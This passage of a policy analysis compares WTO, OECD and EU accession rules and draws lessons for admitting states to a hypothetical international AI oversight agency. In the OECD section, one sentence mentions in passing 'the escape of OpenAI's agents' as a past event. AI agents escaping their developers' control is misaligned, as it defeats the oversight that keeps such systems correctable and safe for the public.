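A WTO-plus commitment is a promise by a joining state that goes beyond the general WTO rules. Few such commitments existed before China joined in December 2001. The most common was a promise to join, or start negotiating to join, an agreement on government procurement that is optional for existing members. Fourteen of the 15 other entrants up to then had made this promise. Former planned economies also promised to keep reporting on their privatization programmes.

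China's accession took 15 years to negotiate. The main text of every other entrant's protocol had at most two pages of standard wording. China's had 11 pages, plus nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from the working party's report. Some terms required more of China than of other members, and others gave those members extra rights against Chinese exports.

| Subject | General WTO rule | China's term | How long it lasted |
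|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping (exporting below the home price) | Investigators normally compare the export price with the home price | They could use another country's prices unless the Chinese producer proved it worked under market conditions | 15 years |
| Surges in imports | Emergency limits need proof of serious injury and normally cover all suppliers | Members could limit Chinese goods alone, on proof of a lesser injury | 12 years |
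| Review of compliance | Members periodically review one another's trade policies | An extra review every year for eight years, then a final one | About 10 years |
| Foreign-language texts | No duty to translate all trade laws | Translate them into English, French or Spanish within 90 days | No end date |
| Export duties | Generally allowed | Banned, except on 84 listed products | No end date |

If a Chinese company sold a bicycle for $100 both at home and abroad, the ordinary comparison would show no dumping. If investigators instead used the price of a similar bicycle in another country, say $140, they would find dumping of $40 and could recommend an extra duty of up to that amount. Members defended this method because the Chinese state influenced many prices.

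The argument continued after the 15 years ended. The United States still uses outside prices for China, and in 2017 the EU changed its law to allow them wherever a state heavily distorts a market. China brought a case against the EU but let it lapse in 2020. An AI agency that put temporary restrictions on a new member would need to specify both when the restrictions end and what members must do then.

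The other terms also had mixed results. In 2009 the United States used the rule on import surges to put a 35 percent tariff on Chinese tyres, and China challenged the tariff and lost. The annual review was much weaker because it carried no penalty, and American officials complained that China would not answer questions in writing. Qin thought China was almost certain to break the translation rule, and the US Trade Representative reported in December 2002 that China was already behind. Members can't infer much about a state's good faith from its failure to meet a condition that is close to impossible.

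### A promise without exceptions

In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico complained about China's export duties and quotas on raw materials such as bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. An export duty makes a material more expensive for foreign factories and can keep it cheaper at home. China argued that some of its duties protected health or conserved scarce resources, which are recognized exceptions in WTO rules.

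In January 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled in a case on raw materials that China could not use these exceptions for its export duties, because its promise to remove the duties contained no reference to the exceptions. Another promise in the same protocol, on the right to import and export, did preserve China's power to regulate trade, so the tribunal had let China rely on the exceptions in an earlier dispute over books and films. The panel that first heard the raw-materials case also concluded that China's evidence would have failed anyway, so the Appellate Body's ruling may not have changed the outcome. A 2014 ruling on rare earths again denied China the exceptions for export duties.

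Most founding members could have charged the same duties without needing a defence. An AI agency could create a similar inequality by accident. If the founding treaty let members delay an inspection during a war or a natural disaster, but a new member's protocol promised access within 24 hours without mentioning exceptions, a tribunal might hold the new member to that promise even during an earthquake. Drafters could avoid this by making every accession promise subject to the treaty's general exceptions.

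### The old route for former colonies

Some countries had to negotiate entry to the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, and a few received special rules. Poland, whose planned economy made tariffs almost meaningless, promised in 1967 to increase its imports from GATT members by 7 percent a year.

Former colonies could join the GATT much more easily. If a colonial power had applied the GATT to a territory, it could sponsor the territory for membership after independence by making a declaration. The new state did not have to negotiate market access or answer a working party's questions. More than 60 countries joined this way, and they could then become founding members of the WTO by accepting its agreements and submitting their own schedules.

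Two neighbouring Pacific states show how much the route to membership mattered. Solomon Islands joined the GATT through British sponsorship in December 1994, days before the WTO replaced it. Vanuatu, which Britain and France had governed jointly, applied to the WTO in 1995. It suspended its application in 2001, partly because of doubts at home about the terms, and joined only in 2012.

Many former colonies also entered the WTO with few commitments and still have few. Tanzania has capped only about 13 percent of its tariffs, while countries that joined after 1995 have capped nearly all of theirs. Existing members lost their best chance to ask for more when they admitted these countries on easy terms. An AI agency could similarly admit states with few chips without a negotiation, but its rules should set a number of chips above which a member has to negotiate full terms.

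### Which entrants members ask for more

In *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011), Krzysztof Pelc of McGill University tested what determines entry terms by comparing those of 18 recent entrants product by product. He used six-digit customs codes, which are detailed enough to separate caffeinated from decaffeinated unroasted coffee. He controlled for many characteristics of each country, and for how heavily it had protected each product before joining, since a country that starts with high tariffs has more to cut.

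Entrants with more valuable markets had to open them further. In ordinary trade rounds, a government with a large market can offer access to it in return for access elsewhere. An applicant cannot do this because existing members do not have to offer new concessions in accession talks. Pelc argues that members' exporters therefore drive the demands, which is consistent with Thailand's list of 261 products.

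Pelc also found that middle-income countries got the strictest terms. Members demanded less of the poorest entrants, and the richest had the most skilled negotiators. Democracies opened their markets more deeply overall but resisted more in key industries. The study compares thousands of products but only 18 countries, so the finding on income is less certain than the one on market value. It also covers only countries that finished the process. If applicants facing the harshest demands gave up, its results would understate what members ask for.

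A middle-income country with two large data centres would be in a weak position in a similar negotiation over AI. Its computing power would attract demands from many members, but it might have only a few officials who understood the technical details.

### Two classes of member

The main complaint against WTO-plus commitments is that they create two classes of member. Before China joined, some governments said that asking applicants for more than existing members had accepted was an abuse of economic power. Others replied that existing members were still adding to their own commitments, so there was some reciprocity. Qin accepts that the extra duties could improve trade with China but thinks special rules for individual members are incompatible with a system based on common rules. Uniform rules are also easier to enforce, because a ruling against one member clarifies the duties of all other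 members.

Defenders of negotiated terms argue that some countries would not have been admitted without them. China's case gives this some support. American negotiators obtained the special rules on dumping and import surges in a bilateral deal in November 1999, and President Bill Clinton's officials used them to persuade Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 237 votes to 197 in May 2000, a margin small enough that the safeguards may well have decided the vote. However, the argument justifies temporary protections better than permanent ones, since members' fears about a new entrant should fade as they see how it behaves.

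Studies by WTO staff associate deeper commitments at accession with faster growth afterward. This is weaker support for strict entry terms, because governments willing to make those commitments may have grown faster anyway.

An AI agency would have a better reason than the WTO to ask more of some members than others. A country with 500,000 advanced chips can do more damage than one with 500, so it should probably accept more inspections. The founders could tie the number of inspections to the number of chips and apply the same formula to themselves, so that new members would have heavier duties only if their computing power justified them.

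### Easier terms for the poorest applicants

In 2001 WTO ministers promised to speed up the entry of least-developed countries, the poorest states as listed by the UN. The following year the General Council adopted guidelines under which members were to show restraint in their demands, accept longer transition periods and provide technical help. Members were also not to make joining the optional agreements a condition of entry.

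In 2012, members added numerical benchmarks because it was hard to measure whether they were showing restraint in their demands on least-developed applicants. Under the benchmarks, such an applicant could set its maximum tariffs at an average of 50 percent for farm goods and 35 percent for most other goods. Negotiators could then start from these figures instead of from everything exporters wanted.

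Eleven least-developed countries have joined under Article XII, nine between 2004 and 2016 and two in 2024. Their accessions took almost 13 years on average, compared with 10.5 for all entrants. Pelc's finding on the poorest entrants suggests that the guidelines may have reduced what these countries had to give up, but the countries still had to answer members' questions and pass the required laws. Many also had small administrations or were recovering from war.

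The WTO (2022) described how its staff gather applicants' requests for help and organize meetings with donors such as the World Bank. An AI agency could go further and pay for the officials who prepare an application, which would cost much less than running a country's regulator.

### An AI agency's working party

An applicant to an AI agency could begin with a memorandum on its AI regime. This would go beyond a compute declaration by describing how the country governs its chips as well as how many it has. It would cover AI laws, the regulator's powers and staff, the owners and foreign customers of data centres, public funding for AI, military use, export controls and past safety incidents.

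The written questions may be the most useful part of the WTO's procedure. A member could ask the middle-income applicant who can shut down a training run at its second data centre at 3 a.m., and how long it would take. If the answer changed between rounds of questions, members would know what to examine on a visit. Asking takes little effort, and members would get the answers before giving the country a vote or any chips.

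If any member could join the working party, the governments with the most to gain would probably do so, including chip exporters, countries with competing laboratories and neighbours worried about the applicant's army. Some of their questions would concern data centre security, and the answers would be useful to a rival's intelligence service. The agency could show sensitive answers only to its technical staff, as with inspection findings. It could also reserve seats for countries without an AI industry and pay for their experts.

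Bilateral bargaining would be the most dangerous part of the WTO process for an AI agency to copy. Even after an applicant agreed to declare its data centres and admit inspectors, one member could withhold its signature until the country let foreign cloud companies own data centres there. A second could demand that it buy chips from a particular supplier. A third, home to a leading AI company, could demand a ban on open model weights and call it a safety measure, though the ban would also protect that company's sales. The applicant could meet every safety standard and still wait years for admission. It might also win over the second member with a large chip order, which would give that member less reason to ask why the applicant's regulator had never inspected anything.

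The agency could limit this by negotiating safety terms only in the full working party and requiring members to link each demand to a duty in the treaty. It could leave chip sales and market access to separate agreements. Without commercial interests, though, members would have less reason to examine applicants closely. Exporters read a WTO applicant's customs laws closely because they expect to sell there. Few companies would have the same reason to study a foreign AI regulator, so the agency would need its own staff to do that work.

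The WTO's pace would also be a problem for an AI agency. An applicant that negotiated for ten years could end up accepting a compute limit based on long-outdated models. Uzbekistan had to submit a new trade memorandum in 2019 because so much had changed since its first. The agency might offer applicants some chips or observer status in return for admitting inspectors during the talks.

The WTO could make China wait 15 years because its members already had most of the markets China wanted access to. As the models of clubs suggest, an AI agency without the United States or China would lack that leverage over either country, and it might have to admit them on lighter terms than smaller members had accepted.

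## How the OECD reviews candidate countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also makes candidates change their laws before they join, but it leaves the judgement to expert committees. Membership brings no tariff cuts. Experts quoted in CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls* (2026) say Thailand and Indonesia want to join to gain credibility, attract investment and lock in reforms at home.

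### From first request to roadmap

A country can ask to join, or it can be approached by the OECD Council, where all 38 members sit. The Secretary-General then prepares a profile of the country, following the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017). The profile covers the country's progress towards joining the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention and its adherence to standards on corporate governance and statistics. The country should also have completed at least one OECD peer review, supplied data for a major OECD publication, and agreed to provide enough staff and money for the process.

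OECD members weigh the facts about a candidate country alongside four broader criteria from a 2004 report by a Japanese ambassador. They consider whether the country is like-minded, whether it is a significant player, whether both sides would benefit, and how its entry would affect the balance of the membership. The criteria have no minimum score, and the Council decides each case separately.

An AI agency could copy the OECD's readiness test by asking candidate countries for a trial inspection and a year of chip data before opening talks.

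If the Council opens talks, it adopts a roadmap that sets out the terms. The candidate then submits an initial memorandum comparing its laws, policies and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. Costa Rica had to state its position on 260 instruments, according to The Tico Times (2015). Romania has had to deal with more than 270, according to Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval*. Many of these instruments are recommendations, which have no legal force but carry a political commitment.

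If a candidate's laws fall short of OECD standards, it proposes changes and a timetable for making them. It can enter a reservation only if that fits existing members' practice. Candidates therefore accept the same written rules as members, whereas China had to accept extra rules to join the WTO. However, the countries that founded the OECD in 1961 never had to pass such a review.

### How the committees decide

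The OECD's (2024) roadmap for Indonesia assigns reviews to 26 committees, on subjects from taxation to shipbuilding, though Indonesian officials usually count 25. For each review, OECD staff collect information and write a background report, which officials from member governments discuss with the candidate and then among themselves. The committee's chair may write to the candidate with a list of problems and recommendations, and a review may take several rounds.

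Each committee decides which laws the candidate must change before the review can end. The group on bribery, for example, requires a country to criminalize the bribery of foreign officials and hold companies liable for it. It also examines whether prosecutors can work without undue influence and whether the law protects people who report bribery. This review goes further than that of the Kimberley Process committee, which checked only the text of diamond laws.

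When a committee is satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion on the candidate's willingness and ability to apply the relevant OECD legal instruments. The Council receives all the opinions as one package and decides unanimously whether to invite the candidate. If invited, the candidate ratifies its accession agreement and becomes a member when it deposits its instrument of accession.

The candidate pays for the OECD's staff time, missions, meetings and translation in advance, based on annual estimates. It must also post an official to Paris and name a contact for every committee. The domestic reforms probably cost more. Dozens of Romanian institutions had to change their laws and procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cel mai mare proiect coordonat de Luca Niculescu* (2026). Daniel Udrescu, a Romanian accountant, has called on the government to publish what it spent (Udrescu, *OCDE, ultimul aviz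 și premierul care își abandonează negocierile*).

### Costa Rica's new laws

The Council opened talks with Costa Rica in April 2015, and 22 committees reviewed the country. Costa Rica joined the Anti-Bribery Convention in 2017. In 2019 its parliament made companies liable for bribery at home and abroad, gave the statistics office more independence, and strengthened the competition authority, which had been a small commission inside a ministry. In February 2020 Costa Rica created a deposit insurance scheme, which OECD economists had recommended. The Council invited the country to join that May, and Costa Rica became a member in May 2021.

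A committee gives its opinion only once it is satisfied, so every delay in Costa Rica's parliament also delayed an opinion, which gave supporters of the laws a strong argument for passing them. It is harder to show that the committees caused any particular law, because their discussions are mostly confidential and some reforms had supporters in Costa Rica before the talks began.

Committees can also let a candidate finish some reforms after it joins. The OECD's *Accession to the Organisation* explains that new members have had to report back to specified committees since 2007. Colombia, which joined in 2020, agreed to keep reporting on informal work and subcontracting, labour inspections, collective bargaining, and violence against trade unionists. Members evidently did not think Colombia had to solve these problems before joining. That may have been reasonable, since no government could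 end such violence by passing a law, but the labour committee gave up its main source of influence when it issued its opinion.

### Eight candidates in late 2026

| Candidate | Roadmap adopted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | June 2022 | 24 of 25 opinions |
| Bulgaria | June 2022 | Final reviews; the government hoped for an invitation by the end of the year |
| Brazil, Croatia, Peru | June 2022 | Reviews unfinished |
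| Argentina | March 2024 | Reviews unfinished |
| Indonesia | March 2024 | Reviews under way; aims to join in 2028 |
| Thailand | July 2024 | One review passed, according to its prime minister; aims to join in 2028 |

Romania is closest to joining. Its lead negotiator, Luca Niculescu, who has since become prime minister, credited the accession process with more than 100 reforms, according to AGERPRES's *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD* (2026). A special parliamentary committee steered the necessary bills through. Romania had 18 opinions in January and 24 on 2 April, but on 3 December it was still waiting for the last one (Lefterescu, *Premierul merge luni la Paris la o conferință OCDE despre investiții*, 2026). Udrescu reports that the Trade Committee has yet to give it. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, thinks Romania could finish by the end of the year,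 according to a ministry statement quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Cel mai important proiect al României după aderarea la NATO și UE*.

Bulgaria's timetable depended on its parliament passing a package of laws by the end of July, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*.

Indonesia's progress is harder to judge. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia pushes legal overhaul as OECD accession 'hits 80%'* (2026) reports the government's claim that the accession process is about 80 percent done. That probably does not mean 80 percent of the committees have approved Indonesia's accession. In June the OECD was still gathering information through 20 questionnaires, and the government expected the technical reviews to take another three to four years, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼加快推进经合组织成员资格进程 技术审议工作力争3至4年内完成* (2026). On that schedule, Indonesia would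 miss its 2028 target. It still has to make bribing foreign officials a crime, and it plans to finish revising its competition and statistics laws in 2027, according to JawaPos's *Prabowo Terima Sekjen OECD, Targetkan Indonesia Jadi Anggota Pertama dari ASEAN* (2026).

Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, announced in November that the Regulatory Policy Committee had found Thai law consistent with OECD recommendations. He also expected a letter with further recommendations by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *Thailand passes 1st regulatory review for OECD membership* (2026). The committee may therefore not have finished its work.

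Political will partly explains the differences in pace. The Council offered to open talks with Argentina, Brazil and four other countries in January 2022, but adopted Argentina's roadmap only after Javier Milei, who strongly favours membership, became president. Brazil received its roadmap under Jair Bolsonaro, another supporter. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has been much less enthusiastic.

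### The shared-values test and Russia

Candidates must also share the OECD's commitment to individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open markets. Indonesia's roadmap calls this "a fundamental requirement for membership". The Council reviews the candidate's commitment regularly and again before the final vote. Members may consider how the candidate behaves in other international organizations. Bilateral disagreements are not supposed to delay a candidate's accession, though Indonesia's lack of diplomatic relations with Israel, an OECD member, has already caused a dispute.

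OECD committees carry out part of the assessment. The Public Governance Committee, for example, reviews the separation of powers and the rule of law. For the rest, the 2017 framework suggests using published measures such as Transparency International's corruption index and the World Justice Project's indicators on the rule of law. The framework sets no minimum score, so a candidate cannot know in advance whether it will pass.

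Russia's candidacy ended for political reasons. The Council opened talks with Russia, Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia in 2007, and the other four joined in 2010. Russia moved more slowly, but in 2012 it joined the Anti-Bribery Convention and the WTO. The Council put the talks on hold in March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, and ended the process on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

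The OECD lost little by ending Russia's candidacy because it could write tax standards without Russia. For an AI agency, breaking off talks with a country that had frontier laboratories would have the same drawback as expelling a member that had them. The agency could instead suspend negotiations over voting rights and access to chips while still offering to send inspectors, although the country might refuse them.

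### AI among the 270 instruments

Candidates must address OECD instruments including the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD Council adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The Recommendation sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and safety, and advises governments on research, skills and regulation. For Indonesia, the Digital Policy Committee will also judge whether policies encourage the responsible use of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

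This requirement is unlikely to change candidates' policies much. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania endorsed the recommendation in 2019, years before they received their roadmaps, and Indonesia endorsed similar principles that year as a member of the G20. The recommendation sets no compute limit and gives nobody the right to enter a data centre. A candidate could satisfy the committee with a sensible national strategy and a data protection law without knowing who was training models on its territory.

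The OECD's procedure for new instruments would be more useful to an AI agency. A candidate must assess itself against any instrument the OECD adopts after the initial memorandum, and between being invited and joining, it must accept new instruments as soon as they appear. An AI agency could use the same rule to prevent applicants from joining under an outdated compute limit.

### Committees for an AI agency

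An AI agency would need far fewer committees than the OECD. Five might be enough for the conditions that the draft treaties contain.

| Committee | What it would review | A reason to withhold its opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Declared chips, data centres and large training runs | Electricity use that the declared chips cannot explain |
| Model evaluation | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and past incidents | A regulator that cannot check a developer's results |
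| Security | Protection of model weights and inspection findings | Staff who could copy weights without anyone noticing |
| Law and enforcement | The regulator's powers, staff and independence | Nobody with the legal power to stop a training run |
| Chip transfers | Resale of chips and rental to foreign customers | Large customers whose owners the state cannot identify |

The main advantage of a review over a simple vote is that the applicant would learn what was wrong. A middle-income country with two data centres might be told that its law was adequate but its regulator needed three more engineers. It could fix that within months, whereas a government that lost a secret vote would have to guess why. Written reasons would also make it harder for a member to block an applicant over a chip contract while claiming to be worried about safety.

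OECD committees work from the candidate's own answers, published information and visits. This is a reasonable way to judge competition policy, because laws and court decisions are mostly public, but it would be a poor way to find a secret training run. A compute committee that relied on a government's account could miss undeclared sites, as nuclear inspectors did when they checked only the buildings Iraq had declared. The agency would need its own inspectors to establish the facts, and the committees could then decide whether those facts justified admission.

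Finding suitable reviewers would also be difficult. Most governments have tax officials who can judge another country's tax system, but few employ people who can test a frontier model. Many of the governments that do are competitors, so showing them security findings would be risky. The agency could appoint experts in their personal capacity and exclude them from reviews where they had a conflict of interest. Governments might then feel less bound by the opinions, because their own officials would not have helped write them.

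Slowness is a bigger problem. Costa Rica took six years to join, and the OECD sets no deadline. Because all committee opinions go to the Council together, the slowest committee determines the pace. Opinions can also go out of date. Romania received its opinion on corporate governance in April 2025 (Petrescu 2026, *Guvernanța corporativă în era AI, perspectiva României la OCDE*). An AI safety review completed that month would have predated the escape of OpenAI's agents by more than a year.

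An AI agency could instead act on each committee's opinion as it arrived. Approval from the compute committee might let a country buy chips for inspected data centres, but the country would get a vote in the agency only after all five committees had approved. Each opinion could expire after a year unless inspectors found that nothing important had changed.

If the United States and China were founders, a review only for applicants would not cover the states that matter most. OECD members also review one another after joining, and each party to the Anti-Bribery Convention must let the others examine how it enforces the rules. The founders of an AI agency could agree to have its committees review them first. Later applicants would then have less reason to complain of a double standard, and the committees would start with the laboratories that pose the greatest danger.

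## How the European Union sets conditions for candidate countries

The European Union (EU) also reviews candidates subject by subject, but most of what they must adopt before joining is binding law. This body of EU law, called the acquis, ran to nearly 80,000 pages when eight former communist countries joined in 2004. In return, members get free trade in a market of about 450 million people, money for farms and poorer regions, and the right for their citizens to live and work in other member states.

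### The Copenhagen criteria

In June 1993 the European Council, where EU heads of government meet, promised in Copenhagen that the countries of Central and Eastern Europe could join once they met three conditions. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It needs a working market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, including the existing body of EU law (the acquis) and the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

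The leaders added that the Union's own "capacity to absorb new members" was an important consideration. No candidate can meet that condition by reforming, so existing members could still avoid keeping the promise of membership.

In Madrid in December 1995, EU leaders added a requirement that candidates adapt their administrations. A country that copies EU food law into its own statutes still needs inspectors, laboratories and courts to apply it.

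A candidate country must sufficiently meet the EU's political criteria before accession talks begin, but it can work on meeting the economic criteria and adopting EU law (the acquis) while the talks continue.

### From screening to ratification

Talks begin with screening, in which the candidate's officials and the European Commission, the EU's executive, compare national law with EU law. They work through 33 chapters, each on a subject such as taxation or energy. Since 2020 the EU has grouped the chapters into six clusters. The first, fundamentals, covers the courts, basic rights, public administration and public procurement, according to Cotidianul's *R.Moldova și Ucraina, tot mai aproape de aderare*.

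Screening also produces benchmarks, the reforms a candidate must complete before it can move on. The Commission reports on the screening results, and member governments then decide whether to open the cluster, according to UNN's *The EU opens the way for Ukraine to the final negotiating clusters* (2026). Европейская правда's *Венгрия сняла вето с первого решения об открытии кластеров 4 и 5* (2026) reports that the governments first invite the candidate to submit its negotiating position and then must agree unanimously on their own position.

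Candidate countries negotiate mostly for extra time to comply, because they cannot change the acquis (the existing body of EU law). Poland, for example, won 12 years in which it could restrict foreigners' purchases of farmland. Existing members can ask for time too, and most kept Polish workers out of their labour markets for part of the first seven years after Poland joined.

A candidate closes a chapter by meeting its closing benchmarks, but it cannot close any chapter until it has met a separate set of interim benchmarks on the rule of law. This stops a government from finishing the easy subjects and leaving judicial reform until existing members are impatient to admit the country. Closure is provisional, and the EU can return to a chapter until the two sides agree on the whole package, as The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed*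 (2026) notes.

Under the 2020 method, members open the fundamentals cluster first and close it last. The method also made it easier to move talks backwards. If a candidate stalls or reverses its reforms, members can pause talks in some areas, suspend them altogether, reopen closed chapters, cut funding or withdraw early access to the EU market. The Commission suggested that some of these penalties should take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. That rule would make it much easier to set a candidate back than to advance it, because moving forward requires every government's agreement.

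When all the chapters are closed, the two sides write an accession treaty. The European Parliament has to approve it, and then the candidate and every member state have to ratify it.

### When conditions work

*Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) compares three explanations for why Central and Eastern European governments adopted EU rules. The governments might have weighed the EU's rewards against the drawbacks of complying, come to believe that the rules were right, or copied them to solve problems at home. The first explanation, called the external incentives model, fitted the paper's case studies best.

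In a later paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier restated what made the incentives effective. Governments had to believe that the EU would admit them if they complied and keep them out if they did not. Compliance with policy rules also depended on how clear the demands were, and compliance with democracy and human rights conditions also depended on what the government in power stood to lose by complying. Before the EU offered membership, these countries had adopted its rules only in scattered cases.

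The joining rule from the club models can express this with two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a state gets in if it complies, and *q* the chance that it gets in anyway. A government will then comply if

(*p* − *q*) × B ≥ c

Suppose a state values membership at 10 and the burden of the reforms at 5. If its chance of admission is 0.9 with the reforms (*p*) and 0.1 without them (*q*), complying raises the expected value of membership by 8, so it complies. If it doubts the EU's promise and *p* falls to 0.4, the increase is only 3, so it does not comply. The increase is also small if the state expects to be admitted whatever it does. With *p* at 1 and *q* at 0.8, it is only 2, even though the state is certain that the EU will keep its promise.

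### The 2004 entrants

Slovakia is the clearest case of members carrying out a threat. In 1997 the Commission judged that Slovakia was the only one of the ten Central and Eastern European applicants to fail on democracy, because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government treated its opponents. EU leaders left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia began talks in February 2000. It finished them in December 2002, at the same time as neighbours that had started two years earlier, and joined the EU in May 2004.

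The EU had not persuaded Slovakia's Mečiar to change because his hold on power depended on the practices it objected to. His successors had much less to lose by complying. *Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) studied Slovakia, Latvia and Turkey and concluded that the EU's democratic conditions worked or failed depending on how much complying would hurt a government politically at home. In Latvia, the EU's call for an easier route to citizenship for Russian-speaking residents was controversial but did not threaten the government's survival, and voters narrowly approved the change in October 1998.

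The 2004 entrants are imperfect evidence for the model. Most of their governments wanted to join Western institutions for security and identity as well as money, and might have adopted many of the rules anyway, though probably not as many in so few years.

### Turkey and the Western Balkans

Turkey became a candidate in December 1999. In 2002 its parliament abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes and allowed broadcasting in Kurdish, and talks opened in October 2005. It has since opened 16 chapters and closed one, on science and research. The terms for the talks made them open-ended, with no guaranteed outcome, and leaders in Germany and France soon argued for something less than membership. Reform slowed as the promise of membership became less believable, which the model predicts. But the Turkish government was also tightening its hold on the courts and the press, so complying would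 have meant giving up more power. It is hard to know whether this or the weaker promise mattered more.

The Western Balkan countries had a similar experience after the EU promised them a future inside the Union in 2003. Only Croatia has joined, in 2013. The following year the incoming Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said that no other country would join for the next five years. *EU Conditionality and Environmental Policy in South-eastern Europe* (2015) describes how conditions in the region tightened as enlargement stalled. North Macedonia changed its name to satisfy Greece, and then faced new objections from other members.

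Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the EU's promise of membership more believable. Montenegro had closed three negotiating chapters in its first 12 years of talks, but it closed 22 more between December 2024 and November 2026. According to Infobae's *Montenegro concluye negociaciones de fiscalidad y política regional* (2026), the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, called the country's 13 closures in 2026 the third-best annual total in the history of enlargement, behind Lithuania and Latvia in 2001.

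Serbia received the same renewed promise but made no substantive progress in the past year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*. The Commission calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only". These differences suggest that a believable promise is necessary but does little when reform would threaten a government's power. Serbia may soon provide a better test, since a student-backed list won its October elections on a platform of transparency and the rule of law. If its talks speed up under a new government while the EU's offer stays the same, the most likely reason will be that reform threatens the new government's power less.

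| Country | Talks opened | Chapters provisionally closed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia | February 2000 | All, by December 2002 | Members since May 2004 |
| Turkey | October 2005 | 1 | Standstill since 2018 |
| Montenegro | June 2012 | 25 | Aims to finish in December 2026 |
| Serbia | January 2014 | 2 | No progress in the past year |
| Albania | July 2022 | 4 | Aims to finish by the end of 2027 |
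| Moldova | June 2024 | 0 | Aims to finish in early 2028 |
| Ukraine | June 2024 | 0 | Aims to finish by the end of 2028 |

### The four front-runners

Montenegro closed its chapters on taxation and regional policy on 19 November. Its government says eight remain, while The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counts ten, probably because it includes two final chapters on institutions and other matters. Montenegro hopes to sign its treaty in June 2027 and join by 2028, but it still has disputes to settle with Croatia, which has a vote like every other member.

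Albania opened all its negotiating clusters in just over a year and had closed four chapters by early November, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). Large protests and a confrontation between the government and the opposition could delay the remaining chapters.

Moldova and Ukraine have each opened four of the six negotiating clusters. On 20 November, after Hungary dropped its objections, ambassadors from the member states approved the screening results for the last two, which ministers could open on or before 15 December. Gert Jan Koopman, a senior Commission official, told Moldovan parliamentarians that their country could close 25 chapters by the end of 2027, but admitted that this was very ambitious (Frunze, 2026, *Republica Moldova ar putea încheia negocierile de aderare la UE în 2028*). Moldova cannot close any until governments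 accept that it has met the interim benchmarks, which the Commission expects to happen in early 2027. Ukraine also hopes to begin closing chapters in 2027 (UA.News, 2026, *Prezydent Rumunii ma nadzieję, że w grudniu zostaną otwarte ostatnie obszary negocjacyjne*). The country has to reform its courts and fight corruption while it is at war.

### Benefits before membership

The EU now gives candidates some benefits before they join. East Journal's *BALCANI* (2026) reports that several Western Balkan countries already belong to the EU's single area for euro payments, and that the region can receive up to €6 billion in grants and loans under a growth plan. On 4 November the Commission proposed a common framework for this gradual integration, covering energy, transport, digital policy and defence (Calea Europeană, *Extinderea UE*, 2026). Kos has said that candidates would still have to meet the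 criteria for each part of the market (Yeni Şafak, *Integrating Western Balkans into EU a strategic priority, Kos says*).

In May the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed going further by making Ukraine an "associate member" of the EU. Its representatives could attend meetings of the EU's institutions without voting, and it would get access to EU funds in stages. Merz described the status as temporary. President Volodymyr Zelensky rejected it as unfair because Ukraine would not have an equal say in decisions, according to Fakti.bg's *Зеленски и Мерц не се разбраха за членството в ЕС*.

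Early benefits make the promise of membership easier to believe, and a government can show them to voters before the next election instead of asking them to wait ten years. But each one leaves the EU with less to offer later. Turkey has had a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995, so it already had much of the trade benefit when its membership talks began. The EU's new method partly deals with this by letting member states withdraw early benefits.

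### What an AI agency could offer

The EU can ask for so much because almost every neighbouring government wants what it offers. In *Europeanisation Beyond the Member States*, Schimmelfennig concluded that market power and supranational regulation were the most important sources of the EU's influence on countries outside it. An AI agency would have neither at first. It could offer chips, access to models and a vote, but it would have to state how many chips, which models and when, because a government cannot weigh vague benefits against definite obligations.

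The agency might not control the reward it offers either, because most of the chips are American designs. If Washington could cancel deliveries after an applicant had passed the required laws and admitted inspectors, *p* would be low even if the agency meant to keep its promise. The United States could raise *p* by promising in the founding treaty to license sales to any state the agency approved.

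The threat of exclusion would be weak against the United States and China. The EU could carry on without Slovakia, but both powers know that an AI agency needs them, so they could expect easier terms if they held out, and *q* in the formula would be high. EU-style conditions would suit the middle-income country with two data centres much better.

An AI agency's conditions would also be less settled than the EU's. A candidate for the EU can read the acquis, and existing members already follow most of it. An AI agency could be just as precise about declaring chips or giving inspectors access within 24 hours. But its rules on when a model is safe would be more like the EU's rule-of-law criteria, which leave candidates arguing with the Commission about whether they have done enough.

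Accession talks can also be slow, and Montenegro's have lasted more than 14 years. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia finished theirs in less than three, but even that might be too slow for AI. With training efficiency tripling each year, a compute limit that was right when those talks opened would have been more than 20 times too high when they closed. Like the OECD, the EU expects candidates to keep up with new rules during the talks.

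The EU's rule of opening the hardest subjects first and closing them last would be easier to copy. For an AI agency, the hardest subjects would be inspectors' access and the regulator's power to stop a training run, and an applicant would have to show that both work before it could close any other subject. The agency could also begin with rewards it can take back, such as remote access to a model. It could end that access within a day if a state shut out its inspectors, but it would struggle to recover 20,000 chips.

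## Vetoes and political bargaining over admission

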